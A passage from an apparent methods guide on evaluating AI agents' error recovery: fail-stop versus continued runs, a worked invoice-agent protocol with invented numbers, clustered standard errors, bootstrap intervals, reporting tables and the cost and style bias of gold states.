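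Dokme and colleagues saved 129 states from simulated customer service, app and tool-use tasks, each just after an agent had naturally made an error, and had 12 models continue from them. GPT-6.1-sol did best, recovering completely in 16% of its runs without help and 27% with a repair plan. Across all models, telling the agent that there was an error, or even where it was, left the correction rate at about 2%, while a repair plan raised it to 11%.

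These rates include 15 errors that nobody could have fixed and 57 for which Dokme and colleagues didn't know of a fix. On the fixable errors in the two environments that every model attempted, the best model completed 54% of recoveries with a plan. The standard is also strict, since the agent has to tell the user about the error in customer-service tasks.

Their results also show that task success alone doesn't measure recovery. In the app tasks, 40 of 84 successful continuations left the original error, sometimes a duplicate payment, in place. A recovery test should therefore check separately whether the agent removed the error, finished the task and left everything else intact.

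Natural errors are usually better for these tests. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), which includes 1,216 recovery tests, argues that errors designed by people are too often simple slips, while agents' own errors tend to be higher-level and harder to notice. The driving experiments also support using natural errors, since a model that learned to handle deliberate pushes got no better at driving by itself.

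### Stopping or continuing after a failure

An evaluator also has to decide what happens when an agent fails a step in an end-to-end run. Shen and colleagues stop EvoCode-Bench runs at the first failure to keep maintenance separate from repair. They add that this failure shows which requirement the agent broke first, and they recommend testing recovery separately.

These are good reasons to report a fail-stop score, but the evaluator can let every run continue and calculate that score afterwards, as in EvoWeb. Stopping a run prevents the evaluator from seeing whether the agent would have recovered. It may also give the agent a hint, because an agent that receives the next request only after passing can infer that its last answer was right.

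The main argument for stopping a run when it fails is that continuing uses more tokens. EvoCode-Bench's multi-round runs used 24.4 billion tokens even with fail-stop scoring, and in the first nine rounds failed attempts produced 1.1 to 3.1 times as much text as successful ones. To use fewer tokens than continuing every failed run would, an evaluator can continue a random quarter of them and give each four times the weight when estimating how often agents recover. The evaluator should still stop any run that is about to affect people or systems outside the test.

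### A protocol for the invoice task

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an office runs the agent on 50 invoices, four times each, from start to finish and saves a snapshot after every step. It also tests extraction, conversion and booking separately from gold states, four times per invoice. The download step needs no separate test because every end-to-end run already starts it from a prepared state. This makes 200 end-to-end runs and 600 single-step tests.

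The office predicts how many runs should pass every check by averaging the products of the step success rates, as described earlier, and compares this with what happened:

| Result | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Predicted to pass every step check | 75% |
| Passed every step check | 70% (140 of 200) |
| Passed every check but damaged something else | 2% (4 of 200) |
| Failed a check but still finished correctly | 9% (18 of 200) |
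| Completed the task | 77% (154 of 200) |

The prediction of 75% is close to the completion rate of 77%, but only because several differences nearly cancel out. The agent passed every check 5 points less often than predicted, perhaps because its own files or history made the work harder. Silent errors lowered the completion rate by another 2 points, and runs that recovered or took another valid route raised it by 9.

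Next, the office measures the harm done by a misread total, which happened in 40 of the 200 runs. For 12 invoices, the agent read the total correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others. The office restarts the agent just before the currency conversion, five times per invoice from each version:

| State before the conversion | Restarts that completed the task |
|---|---|
| Gold state | 95% (57 of 60) |
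| Agent's own state with the correct total | 90% (54 of 60) |
| Agent's own state with the wrong total | 30% (18 of 60) |

A misread total lowers the agent's chance of finishing by 60 points, which is c₂ in the earlier formula for the end-to-end shortfall. The agent misreads 20% of totals, so eliminating these errors would raise its completion rate by about 0.20 × 60 = 12 points, from 77% to about 89%. If the agent instead learned to check its figures, and so finished 60% of the runs in which it misread a total rather than 30%, its completion rate would rise by about 6 points.

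The estimate comes only from invoices that the agent sometimes reads correctly. The agent misread four other invoices in all four runs, so it never reached a good state of its own on those. It might also be less likely to notice its mistakes on those four.

Repeated runs on the same invoice tend to have the same result, so 200 runs contain less information than 200 separate invoices would. The standard error of the completion rate is approximately

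√( p(1 − p)/N × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] )

where p is the completion rate, N is the number of runs, m is the number of runs per invoice and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same invoice. With p = 0.77, N = 200, m = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the standard error is 4.7 points. Treating the runs as independent would give 3.0. Running each invoice 40 times instead of four would reduce the error only to 4.3 points, while using 200 different invoices once each would reduce it to 3.0. The office still needs some repeated runs, because they show how consistent the agent is and provide good and damaged versions of the same step.

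To calculate a confidence interval for a difference between tests, the office can use the method of Dokme and colleagues. It draws 50 invoices at random from its set, allowing repeats, and keeps all the results for each invoice together. It recalculates the difference and repeats the process 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the recalculated differences is the confidence interval.

The 5-point gap between the predicted and actual shares of error-free runs may be due to chance. If the gap varies between invoices with a standard deviation of 25 points, its standard error over 50 invoices is 25/√50, or about 3.5 points. The 60-point effect of a misread total is much clearer. Even with a standard deviation of 35 points over 12 invoices, its standard error would be only about 10 points.

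### What to report

A report should state how the evaluator handled resets, retries and failures. For the invoice agent, it could say:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Reset rule | Before each single-step test, the evaluator replaced the files and history with gold versions. End-to-end runs had no resets. |
| Attempts allowed | One attempt per run, with no retries after a failed check |
| Scoring after a failure | Runs continued to the end. The fail-stop score is also available. |
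| Step and completion rates | Success rates for each step and for whole runs on the same 50 invoices |
| Consistency | The agent completed 45 invoices at least once and 30 in all four runs. |

Consistency matters because a score that counts the best of several attempts can hide unreliable work. In round 3 of EvoCode-Bench, 26.9% of agent-task pairs passed in at least one of four attempts, but only 7.7% passed in all four. Part of that difference comes from fail-stop scoring, under which an attempt had to pass the first two rounds to reach the third.

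### Cost and the style of the gold state

The obvious objection to using both designs is the extra work. In the invoice example, the 600 single-step tests take about as much work as 150 full runs, and the 180 restarts, which cover two steps each, take as much as 90. The whole protocol therefore takes a little more than twice as much work as the end-to-end runs alone. Snapshots usually take little time or storage. Those in *RippleCP* took an average of 4 seconds to save and 10 to restore, and used about 14 megabytes each. *SPROUT* reduces storage further by saving only what changed since the last snapshot.

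An evaluator can also save money by testing only the step where most runs fail. To measure the harm from an error, the evaluator can compare the agent's own good and damaged states, which doesn't require a reference solution or gold states.

Another objection is that a gold state can favour agents that work in the same style as its author. An agent that prefers many small files may struggle with a reference program written as one large file, even if it would have done well building on its own code. Shen and colleagues reduce this problem in scoring by testing only what a program does and having reviewers check that a different design could pass. But in the single-round tests, the agent still has to build on the reference code.

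To check how much a result depends on the starting code, an evaluator can have two people write gold states in different styles and test every agent on both. If an agent's score changes a lot between the two, the evaluator should report both scores, because an average would hide the difference. The evaluator can also use good states from several agents' own runs, as long as every agent is tested on all of them.
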